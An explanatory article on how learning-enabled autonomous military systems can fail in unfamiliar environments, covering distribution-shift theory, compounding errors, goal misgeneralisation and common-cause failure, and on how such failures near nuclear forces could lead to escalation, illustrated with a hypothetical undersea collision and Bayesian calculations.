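# Autonomous military systems in unfamiliar environments and the risk of nuclear escalation

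## Autonomous systems, unfamiliar environments and nuclear stability

Autonomous military systems are drones, vessels, vehicles and munitions that carry out a task without moment-to-moment human direction. Many newer ones use machine learning, so part of their behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules a programmer wrote. These systems can behave in ways their makers did not foresee when the place, weather or opponent differs from those in the data. Some scholars of nuclear strategy fear that such behaviour near another country's nuclear forces could cause an accident or turn a limited clash into a nuclear crisis.

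Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the latest yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of them were on ballistic missiles at high alert, and nearly all of these were Russian or American. All nine are also investing in military AI and in more autonomy for their forces, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI wrote in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025).

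### Automated, autonomous and learning-enabled systems

An automated system, such as an airliner's autopilot that holds a set height and heading, follows fixed rules in a setting that its designers could largely foresee. An autonomous system receives a task and then works for some time without supervision. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored list is autonomous in this sense, even if programmers wrote all its rules by hand.

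A learning-enabled autonomous system does similar work, but it learns part of its behaviour from data. For a drone that searches for tanks, for example, engineers feed a neural network thousands of labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels, instead of writing down what a tank looks like. The network may then respond to the outline of a tank or to something that happened to appear alongside tanks in the pictures, and the engineers cannot easily tell which.

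The borders between these categories are disputed, partly because regulation may depend on them. An autonomous weapon is commonly characterised as one that, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2025, India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition because looser wording might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answered that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Both definitions leave out machines that matter a good deal near nuclear forces, such as an unarmed vessel that follows a submarine and reports its position.

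Researchers also use the words loosely. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), an influential early paper, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green mostly used "autonomous" to mean rule-based systems. They observed that such systems often do badly in novel situations because they can only follow the rules they have. They attributed further weaknesses to machine-learning systems. An opponent can craft inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or tamper with its training data, and a network can also learn something other than what its designers intended. Failures of rule-based systems, such as the American Patriot air-defence system, are therefore evidence about machine-learning systems only by analogy.

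### What makes an environment unfamiliar

An environment is unfamiliar to a machine when it lies outside the machine's design conditions, meaning the range of places, weather, targets and opponents for which engineers trained and tested the machine. A harbour that sailors have charted for centuries can be unfamiliar to an autonomous vessel trained on data from the open ocean. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions change slightly or in an unforeseen way.

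An environment can be unfamiliar to an autonomous system because nobody has mapped the terrain or seabed, or because shelling or silt has changed it since the survey. Fog, ice or dust can also make it unfamiliar, as can water whose temperature and salt content bend sound and so change a hull's echo. New equipment has the same effect, whether a replacement camera on a drone or a type of vehicle that was not in the training pictures.

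Jamming is worse than bad weather in that it can cut off both satellite positioning and the radio link to an operator who might have corrected the system's errors. Yet Chernavskikh and Palayer name electronic warfare, where those links may fail, as one of the settings in which armed forces value autonomy most. Demand for autonomous systems is therefore strong in some of the settings where their behaviour is hardest to test beforehand.

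An adaptive opponent poses a different problem from weather, which varies independently of the machine and can therefore be sampled in testing. The opponent looks for a decoy, paint scheme or false signal that fools the machine, then keeps using it.

The mismatch between the conditions a system was designed for and those it encounters can look minor from outside. Horowitz and colleagues recall that in 2007 eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. The cause was a software error unrelated to machine learning, and the date line's location was well known.

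### Second strikes, stability and escalation

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Britain's depends on submarines. At least one is always on patrol (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*), so an attacker who destroyed every base in Britain would still face the submarine's missiles.

Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. It depends heavily on each side's confidence in its own second strike. Kristensen and Korda use missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads to illustrate how that confidence can fail. One such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, and leaders who expect an attack may feel pressed to launch early, before they lose their weapons on the ground.

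Counterforce is attack on an opponent's military forces, here mainly its nuclear forces and their command systems. Multiple-warhead missiles aimed at silos are nuclear counterforce weapons. A precise conventional missile can also be used for counterforce if it can hit a mobile launcher, as can an uncrewed vessel that trails a submarine until a warship can sink it.

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, sensors, launchers or command links. Russia's Iskander system can launch short-range missiles with either kind of warhead, and American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks. According to Kristensen and Korda, five states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) field dual-capable missiles, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states operate dual-capable aircraft. An attacker trying to weaken only the enemy's conventional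 forces may hit nuclear ones by accident, and a defender cannot tell which kind of warhead an incoming missile carries.

Researchers distinguish three kinds of escalation by the actor's intent. Suppose one state sends an uncrewed underwater vehicle to look for submarines off a rival's coast.

- Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. The vehicle's navigation fails and it rams one of the rival's missile submarines.
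- Inadvertent escalation comes from an intended act that crosses a threshold the actor did not know about. The vehicle follows a missile submarine exactly as ordered, and its commander has no idea that the rival treats such tracking as preparation for a first strike.
- Deliberate escalation is a choice. The government orders an attack on the submarine, knowing what it is and what may follow.

Learned behaviour is hard to classify under this scheme. If the commander wanted the vehicle to follow only attack submarines, but its software mistook a missile submarine for one, the commander intended the order but not the pursuit of that submarine. This is an accident under the definition that Horowitz and colleagues use. The rival's navy would see the same sonar track whether or not the pursuit was intended. An accident can also lead to deliberate nuclear use, because a government that believes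 it is about to lose its deterrent may choose to use it.

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they note that accidents have raised tension between states many times without leading to escalation. This history gives some reason for calm, but it comes almost entirely from forces in which people steered the ships and flew the aircraft.

### Where autonomy meets nuclear weapons

Horowitz and colleagues identified three areas where autonomy could affect the chance of nuclear use, and Chernavskikh and Palayer used almost the same division six years later.

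Automation in nuclear command and early warning is decades old. Radars and satellites raise alarms automatically. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter. Once its operators had switched it on, sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected explosions and the system lost contact with the General Staff, it would pass authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was and whether it entered service.

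Another concern is uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo that will reportedly operate autonomously after release. Russia said it tested Poseidon in October 2025, and the next month it launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry the torpedo. Kristensen and Korda think the submarine may enter service in late 2026. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an enemy could hack an uncrewed nuclear platform, or its operators could accidentally lose control of it.

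Autonomy is also used in conventional systems that operate near nuclear forces, such as reconnaissance drones over missile bases, vessels that listen for submarines, and munitions that seek out radars. These systems carry no nuclear weapons, but they matter most for the question of unfamiliar environments, largely because existing restraints do not cover them. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a drone that strays over a bomber base involves no such decision until the other side has to respond. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, notes that the United States refers to "human control" for nuclear decisions but only to "human judgement" for conventional weapons, which leaves it unclear which standard applies to platforms with both roles.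 Horowitz and colleagues expected cautious bureaucracies to keep immature machine learning away from nuclear operations in particular. There is less reason to expect the same caution with a cheap surveillance drone.

Chernavskikh and Palayer report that Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

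Analysts disagree about how much these systems threaten second-strike forces. Horowitz and colleagues thought that autonomy might improve counterforce capabilities, but that it was more likely to be seen as doing so. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term, since destroying submarines, silo fields and scattered airbases still takes a lot of firepower. They regard smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, as more exposed. The survivability of large arsenals is a good answer to the fear that autonomous systems will work too well, but a weaker one to the fear that they will behave erratically, because a vehicle that could not disarm a country could still ram a submarine.

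### What nuclear-armed states have adopted

Little is publicly known about the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda write that AI and machine learning now contribute to many of these systems, despite the secrecy around them in all nine nuclear-armed states. They add that the prevailing assumption is that the software is used for supporting work, such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. This assumption may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

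Saalman's survey of uncrewed and conventional systems is the fullest, and covers China, India and the United States. In China, she lists the GJ-11 uncrewed combat aircraft, the JARI uncrewed surface vessel and several underwater vehicles. India has the Ghatak combat drone and has worked on underwater vehicles for surveillance, decoy and strike missions. The United States has tested AI-piloted aircraft, including the XQ-58A Valkyrie and the X-62 VISTA, which Saalman places among systems that could operate alongside and support nuclear platforms. The United States discusses AI and nuclear weapons most fully in its official documents, with China "a distant second". Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all.

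Much of this evidence comes from technical journals, press reports and industry material, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to call a product intelligent. The label "AI-enabled" also doesn't specify whether a system learned its behaviour from data, how long it acts alone, or under what conditions it was tested. Those details would show how unpredictable the system is. There is no survey comparable to Saalman's for the other six nuclear-armed states.

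Nuclear-armed states are also disclosing less about their forces. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Britain stopped publishing its warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same. China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in 2024, but a Chinese white paper of November 2025 went back to the vaguer phrase "relevant weapon systems". Even governments that agree on human control have no common definition of it, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* points out.

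More recent commentary is more urgent but gives little detail about actual systems. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), an editorial for the Arms Control Association, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into conventional forces and nuclear command. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure, and says India "launched such an attack" in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda's account supports only part of this claim. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that they assess to have nuclear missions, but they call the strikes conventional and do not attribute them to autonomous weapons. Both governments also took steps to keep the fighting below the nuclear level.

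### Two claims

The concern took shape between 2018 and 2020. In 2018, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn published a paper on AI and nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Horowitz and colleagues presented a draft of their own paper at a workshop in January 2018 and released it in December 2019. SIPRI published a volume of essays edited by Vincent Boulanin in May 2019 and a report by Boulanin and colleagues in June 2020. The political scientist James Johnson also wrote on AI and strategic stability in 2020.

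This literature contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the unpredictability of autonomous systems adds to the risk of nuclear use. Whether it does depends on how these systems compare with crewed ships and aircraft, whose crews also get lost and misidentify targets. Horowitz and colleagues themselves thought that well-designed automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that expressed hope that better reconnaissance would give mistrustful governments more credible information about each other. To support the claim, evidence must show that autonomous systems fail more often than crews, or in ways that are harder to foresee or stop, and that these failures happen where nuclear forces are involved.

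Horowitz and colleagues only partly support the second claim, that defence communities underestimate this danger. They described the weaknesses of machine learning as "fairly well-understood" among technical experts in the American defence community. They worried more about incentives, because armed forces trade safety against effectiveness, and a state that fears losing its second-strike capability may accept risks that a secure state would refuse. A government that knowingly accepts a danger has not underestimated it, and neither have engineers whose warnings never reach the commander who deploys the system.

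## Why learned behaviour is hard to predict outside its training conditions

### What a test result covers

A test result supports conclusions only about conditions like those in the test. Suppose engineers run 300 independent trials of a drone's target-recognition software and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n trials without a failure the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

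The rule assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions the drone will meet in service. If all 300 trials took place over one desert range in summer, the 1% limit holds only for that range in summer. Another thousand trials there would tighten the limit but give no information about how the drone would perform in a wet forest.

Unfamiliar conditions can cause most of a system's failures even when they are uncommon. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a system fails on 0.1% of missions in familiar conditions and 20% in unfamiliar ones, and that 5% of its missions are unfamiliar. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the rate in familiar conditions. More than nine in ten of its failures happen on unfamiliar missions. Engineers who ran 300 trials in familiar conditions alone would have a 74% chance of seeing no failure, compared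 with about 4% if they drew the trials from the true mix of missions.

Nobody knows the true mixture before a war. Developers of self-driving cars can at least test on the roads their cars will use. Google's cars had covered more than two million kilometres by 2016, and Google still wanted considerably more testing, according to *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons that choose targets by machine learning.

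Developers also cannot test every possible condition. If ten features of the surroundings, such as light, wind and vehicle type, can each take five values, there are nearly ten million combinations. The office of the US Air Force's chief scientist concluded that autonomy software has too many possible states for anyone to test each one. Paul Scharre quotes the office in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a mid-2010s report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank.

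### A limit on error in new conditions

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem on how far a model's error can rise when it moves from one set of conditions to another. Let s stand for the training conditions and t for the conditions in use. Let H be the family of models that the engineers could have produced, and h the one they chose. For every h in H:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + D(s, t) + λ

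- εₜ(h) is the model's error rate in use.
- εₛ(h) is its error rate in the training conditions, which ordinary testing measures.
- D(s, t) measures the difference between the two sets of conditions. Take two models from H and compare how often they disagree in s with how often they disagree in t. D is the largest gap that any pair in H produces. (Papers usually write it as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence.)
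- λ is the lowest total error, adding s and t together, that any single model in H can achieve. It represents what no one model can fit.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest total error. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than in the training conditions, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

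For example, if a model errs on 1% of targets in training conditions, D is 15% and λ is 2%, the theorem implies that it errs on at most 18% of targets in use. Its actual error rate may be much lower.

To use the bound, a tester needs values for D and λ. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that D can be hard to estimate in practice because it is the largest value over all pairs of models. Estimating D also requires samples from the new conditions. λ is even harder to estimate because doing so usually requires labelled examples from the new setting, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains. *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models, says that researchers often assume λ is small and ignore it.

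That assumption may be reasonable for product reviews, but it is riskier in war. Suppose every long truck under canvas in a drone's training pictures carried timber, but such trucks carry nuclear missiles in the country where the drone later flies. The same picture then needs a different label in each place, so no model given only the picture can be right in both. Training on more pictures of timber trucks will not help.

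The usual remedy for distribution shift is broader training data, which brings s closer to t and so lowers D. It works best when engineers also test broadly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose makers train it on many kinds of terrain but validate it only in temperate parts of Europe. As they repeatedly adjust it to do well in those trials, it may get worse in tropical or East Asian settings, even those in its training data. This is overfitting to the validation setting, a familiar problem in machine learning.

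Using large pretrained models takes the same remedy further. Developers train them on enormous collections of images or text, then adapt them to a narrower task. This should help a system recognise ordinary vehicles in ordinary weather, but it should help less with identifying a rival's newest submarine by sound, since navies do not publish such recordings.

The theorem guarantees little about such models. Making the family of models more flexible can lower λ but never raise it, because there are more candidates for the best joint model. It can also raise D but never lower it, because there are more pairs that might disagree. With a flexible enough family, D can reach 100%, and the bound is then consistent with the model failing every time. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for large models, but it doesn't show that they perform badly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the stronger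 claim that brittleness is well documented, especially as systems become more advanced and multifunctional. Testing that claim requires experiments.

### How errors build up

A self-steering vehicle's actions affect what it senses next. One wrong turn can take it somewhere its training did not cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Errors do not compound this way in a photo classifier, because mislabelling one photograph does not change the next.

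Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a task has k steps, and the system departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert visited. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result: the number of extra wrong steps, compared with the expert, grows at most in proportion to εk² and cannot exceed k. The system can make its first mistake at any of the k steps. It may then be unable to recover, and in the worst case every remaining step is wrong.

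With an error rate (ε) of 0.1% per step and a task of 100 steps, isolated errors would cause 0.1 wrong steps on average, while compounding errors could cause up to 10. In a task of 300 steps, isolated errors would cause 0.3 wrong steps and compounding errors up to 90. Long missions without contact are therefore harder than short ones, even if the software is equally accurate at each step.

The squared growth can be avoided. In DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the learner acts for itself during training and an expert supplies the correct action for whatever situation it gets into. This teaches the learner how to recover. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the method replaces k² in the bound with μk, where μ reflects how much a single mistake can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards. μ is small for a drone that can easily fly back after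 drifting off course.

But no later action can make up for some mistakes, such as ramming a submarine. In those cases μ may be as large as k, and the squared growth returns. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also shows that methods that query an expert cannot beat simple copying in the worst case. DAgger also requires the learner to make its mistakes during training, which a navy can allow off its own coast but can hardly allow beside a rival's submarine base.

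Few military vehicles rely on imitation alone. Developers of self-driving cars combine learned components with handwritten rules and fail-safes, as UNIDIR's 2016 paper notes, and weapon makers can do the same. Errors can still feed back into later decisions in a mixed design. An underwater vehicle that finds its position by comparing the seabed with a map uses its last estimate to decide which part of the map to search. If silt has changed the seabed and the vehicle matches it to the wrong part of the map, the next search starts in the wrong place.

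### Confident mistakes

A classifier usually gives a percentage with its answer, which an operator may take for the chance that the answer is right. Training a simple classifier to separate tanks from trucks produces a boundary between the two groups. The software scores each new picture by how far it lies to one side of the boundary, then uses a standard formula to convert the score to a percentage. A score of 2 becomes 88%, a score of 4 becomes 98% and a score of 8 becomes 99.97%.

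The score measures how far a picture is from the boundary, not how closely it resembles the training pictures. If a picture of a combine harvester lies far out on the tank side, the classifier will label it a tank with near certainty, although the training data contained nothing like it. The classifier cannot output "neither", because its two percentages must add up to 100.

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed that neural networks could classify an image as an animal or other object with more than 99.6% confidence when people saw only static or wavy lines. The researchers had searched for images that would have this effect, so the study shows that such mistakes are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur. CNAS draws the more useful lesson that the errors are alien to people. A soldier can guess that a colleague might confuse two similar tanks in fog, but has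 no similar intuition about what will confuse a network.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, makes the broader claim that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably catch these failures in real time. Theory supports the weaker claim that the outputs can be confident and wrong. Some unfamiliar objects will fall near the boundary, where the classifier is rightly unsure, and it will classify others correctly. But a high confidence percentage does not distinguish a familiar object from an unfamiliar one far from the boundary.

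Engineers can adjust a network's raw confidence percentage until answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but the adjustment relies on data from known conditions. They can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but networks trained on the same pictures may give the same wrong answer.

A separate detector for unfamiliar inputs is more promising. In the earlier illustration, suppose that a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar missions and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that operators cancel every flagged mission. Failures fall from about 1.1% of planned missions to about 0.2%. However, operators cancel about 9% of missions, half of them needlessly, which a commander in a crisis may not accept.

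The calculation also assumes that the unfamiliar missions the detector misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches. An enemy who builds a decoy to look familiar will make that assumption false. A detector that examines only the picture also cannot flag the timber truck that is now a missile launcher, because the picture has not changed. Even a correct warning helps only if the machine has something safe to do next. Providing that safe action is part of designing runtime monitors, which are separate checks that restrict or stop a system in use.

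### When a system learns the wrong goal

A system can also keep all its skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong purpose, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, a navy might train an uncrewed vessel to follow attack submarines by rewarding it in exercises where the only submarine in the area is an attack submarine. A vessel that learned to follow any submarine would get the same score as one that learned to follow only attack submarines, but in waters where missile submarines also sail, it would follow those too.

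Because the vessel in this example navigates well, keeps its distance and stays in contact, its error is more serious than a navigation failure that leaves it drifting. The navy specified the right objective, but the training data did not distinguish it from another one. The error therefore differs from the first kind in the definition of machine-learning accidents that UNIDIR's 2016 paper quotes, in which designers specify the wrong objective.

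The same paper suggests that a weapon might come to pursue something like area denial against friendly forces as well as enemies, which could cause unintended escalation in a crisis. This is still conjecture about weapons, but the underlying problem applies to any design, because a finite set of exercises is always consistent with more than one goal. Engineers can vary the exercises so that a system that follows any submarine no longer gets a perfect score, but only if they first recognise that the system could learn that goal.

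### Copies that fail together

A navy can install the same trained model on every vessel in its fleet, and the copies then share any flaw the model has. Many vessels can therefore fail at once for the same reason. This is called common-cause failure, and it can make a fleet dangerous even if each vessel rarely fails.

If each of 100 vessels has a 1% chance of failing during a crisis, one will fail on average, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more vessels fail is tiny. If they happen only when a single condition, such as an unusual layer of cold water, triggers the same flaw in every vessel, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. The failure rate per vessel is the same in both cases, so testers who try vessels one at a time may not notice the difference.

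In his CNAS report, Scharre contrasts autonomous weapons with people, who err in their own ways, so that thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, but argues that militaries must consider the "aggregate damage potential" of all the weapons of one type operating at the same time.

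Human crews can also be misled together, for example by a false report that a rival has put to sea, because they go through the same schools and read the same intelligence. Still, a captain can doubt the report, and some captains will do so more readily than others. Using the same software on every vessel also has an advantage, since engineers can correct a flaw across the fleet with one update, provided they have found the flaw and the vessels are within radio reach.

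Buying from several manufacturers would reduce the risk if their products differed, but the products may be similar if each company starts from the same pretrained model or the same public set of images.

### When opposing systems meet

Each side's system has to work in an environment that includes the other side's system, but neither side can train against its real opponent. CNAS points out that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms. Each side therefore trains against stand-ins that its engineers built from intelligence reports and guesswork. The difference between the stand-in and the real opponent is another distribution shift, which the opponent has reason to keep large.

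The enemy also chooses the conditions. In the earlier illustration, 5% of missions were unfamiliar and the system failed on about 1.1% overall. An enemy who can create unfamiliar conditions on every mission raises the failure rate to 20%. An enemy who finds conditions in which the system always fails can raise it to 100%. The average failure rate in peacetime trials does not predict either of these rates.

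Two systems can also interact badly even when no one is trying to fool them. Suppose one country's patrol vessel has learned to keep its distance by speeding up when another craft approaches. A rival's vessel has learned to close in on craft that speed away from it, because those were usually hiding something. Both behaviours worked well in training against crewed ships. When the two vessels meet, each speeds up in response to the other, and the chase may end in a collision or inside a country's territorial waters.

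*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of UNIDIR's research by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), calls these hidden interactions. They can create feedback loops that neither designer intended, and Spazian and colleagues think they may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. Some researchers fear a "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", in which trading programs played a part. The analogy fits exchanges between missile defences or drone swarms better than an encounter between two vessels, because a chase at sea lasts long enough for someone ashore to notice, provided the radio link works.

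The number of possible encounters grows quickly. If two vessels can each choose from ten manoeuvres and each makes five moves, there are ten billion possible sequences. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners from different makers works together because the makers follow a common published standard, but rival navies have no such standard. The EFF (2018), an American digital-rights organisation, considered interactions between military AI systems the greatest risk of military AI and described them as "impossible to model", which is too strong as a general statement about interacting machines.

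Rival states also learn about each other when their ships and aircraft meet, which happens often in peacetime. But the data from these encounters describe peacetime behaviour. A navy may keep some modes of operation for war so that the enemy cannot prepare for them, and any software update can make earlier observations out of date.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Drawing on *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel's (2020) study of predictability and understandability in military AI, Spazian and colleagues write that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable. Both depend partly on the environment and partly on how well the person concerned can understand the system.

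Designers know the most, because they have the network itself and can run it as often as they like, but they don't have a list of the inputs that produce wrong answers. A trained network often gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so UNIDIR's 2016 paper can mislead when it calls machine-learning systems "stochastic". Complex autonomous systems may behave predictably in most conditions, and Scharre regards it as a common misunderstanding to call them simply "unpredictable". But nobody can say with confidence in which conditions they will fail.

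UNIDIR (2021) calls such failures "known unknowns", inevitable but impossible to anticipate. That is more true of particular failures than of failure in general, because designers can use representative trials to estimate how often a system will fail without knowing how. Spazian and colleagues add that knowing that all autonomous systems fail may itself be a basis for anticipating harm.

Operators know less than designers about how a system will behave, but part of that gap is avoidable. If testers discover that a vessel's software confuses fishing boats with patrol craft in fog, the flaw will still surprise a sailor who has not read their report, but one who has can keep the vessel away from fishing grounds on foggy days. Operators can also learn from experience how a machine tends to behave, as crews do with ships, but a software update may suddenly change that behaviour.

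An opponent sees only the machine's behaviour and has to infer what its owner wants. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous system on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends it. The guards who fired the shots were relying on a convention that human soldiers understand. They could not know that the system did not recognise it, and they may conclude that its commander ordered the response.

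Better testing and training can make a system more predictable to its designers and operators without making it more predictable to an opponent. Armed forces often prefer this. According to UNIDIR's 2016 paper, a commander would presumably not want friendly autonomous weapons to act too predictably if this made them easier to counter. A state could calm a nervous rival by explaining how its patrol vessels react when another craft approaches, but the rival could then use that explanation to evade the vessels or lure them away.

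## How an autonomous system's error could lead towards nuclear use

An autonomous system's mistake near nuclear forces leads to nuclear use only if people make further decisions. Someone on the other side has to notice the mistake, interpret it and respond, and the system's owner then has to interpret that response. Strategists have proposed several pathways from such a mistake to nuclear use, each with different assumptions. Following one hypothetical accident through each pathway shows where they differ.

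### An invented collision

States A and B both have nuclear weapons and are in a dispute over an island. A has sent an autonomous undersea vehicle to follow one of B's missile submarines. The vehicle learned in the open ocean to judge its distance from a hull by sound and to stay two kilometres behind. The submarine turns along the edge of the sea ice, where fresh meltwater lies on top of salt water and bends sound in a way not found in the vehicle's training data. The vehicle overestimates its distance, speeds up to return to two kilometres and hits the submarine's stern.

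The crew feel a blow and the submarine loses much of its speed. Their captain may not have known that anything was following them. He cannot tell whether A ordered the collision, whether more vehicles are nearby, or whether this one carried a charge that failed to explode. B's leaders will learn nothing unless he radios home, but A may locate him from the signal.

Once B's leaders hear, they can telephone A, sink any other vehicle they find, send more submarines to sea or disperse their mobile missiles. Everything except the call would look threatening to A.

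A knows even less than B. Its vehicle reports home only twice a day, so A's commanders notice nothing until it misses a report. Reports are also missed when ice covers the vehicle's aerial, so the commanders' first sign of trouble may be B's submarines leaving port. They don't know about the collision, so B's move looks unprovoked, and they may raise their own alert. A's engineers might eventually suspect an accident, but the vehicle and its records are on the seabed.

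### A malfunction taken for an attack

In the simplest pathway, B concludes that A rammed the submarine on purpose and responds to an attack that never happened.

How likely B should think an attack is depends on more than the collision. Suppose that if A were attacking B's submarines, such a collision would occur with probability 0.5, and that if A were not attacking, an ordinary malfunction would cause one with probability 0.02. Let p be B's belief in an attack just before the collision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the belief afterwards:

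P(attack | collision) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.02(1 − p))

In calm times B might put the chance of an attack at 1%. After the collision, the formula raises that to 0.005 / 0.0248, or about 20%. In the middle of a crisis B might already put the chance at 20%, and the same collision, with the same damage to the submarine, raises it to 0.1 / 0.116, or about 86%.

The value of 0.02 is the weakest part of this calculation. B probably estimated it from peacetime encounters, but the vehicle was in water unlike any it had trained on, where its failure rate may be many times higher. The table shows how much a higher rate would change the result.

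| B's belief in an attack before the collision | Belief afterwards, if accidents have probability 0.02 | Belief afterwards, if accidents have probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 4% | 51% | 9% |
| 20% | 86% | 38% |

If the true accident rate at the ice edge is 0.2, B should end the crisis case believing there is a 38% chance that the incident was deliberate. Because it relied on peacetime figures, it instead puts the chance at 86%. The table also implies that the more A has boasted about the reliability of its vehicles, the less willing B will be to believe in an accident.

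B could make a similar error when vehicles run copies of the same software. Suppose a second vehicle rams another of B's submarines an hour later, also near the ice. If B treats malfunctions as independent, the second collision is again 25 times as likely under attack as under malfunction, and B's belief that it is under attack rises to 86%, even from the calm starting point of 1%. But a flaw that caused one collision could easily cause the other. If the chance of a second malfunction, given the first, is 0.4, B learns very little from the second collision, and its belief should rise only from 20% after the first collision to 24%.

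A will want to explain that the incident was an accident. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that it is hard to show that a software accident was an accident, and that an outsider cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A telephone call helps little because an attacker would probably call too. If an innocent A would certainly call and an attacking A would do so four times in five, the call lowers B's belief that A is attacking from 86% only to 83%. It would be better evidence if A brought every vehicle to the surface and sent it home. If an innocent A would do this with probability 0.9 and an attacking A with probability 0.05, B's belief falls to 26%. However, radio works poorly under water, so A may be unable to recall its vehicles quickly.

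B also has to consider that a third state may have caused the collision. Horowitz and colleagues describe "catalytic" escalation, in which an outsider hacks one country's autonomous system and uses it against another country, hoping to set the two against each other. Even if the collision was clearly not a malfunction, that would not prove that A had ordered it.

There are good reasons to doubt that this pathway would lead to nuclear use. A navy that wanted to destroy B's submarines would fire torpedoes at as many as it could find, and would be unlikely to start by ramming one. If the probability that an attack would produce a lone collision is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the crisis belief ends at 38% even with the low accident rate. An error alarms an opponent most when it resembles what a competent attacker would do, so a torpedo that an autonomous vehicle fired by mistake would be much more dangerous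 than a collision.

Crewed submarines have also collided without disaster. In March 1993 the American attack submarine *Grayling* hit a Russian missile submarine in the Barents Sea. The two governments were on good terms and treated the collision as a diplomatic embarrassment. This fits the calculation, in which a low starting belief is the main reason for reassurance, but it is weaker evidence about a collision during a crisis.

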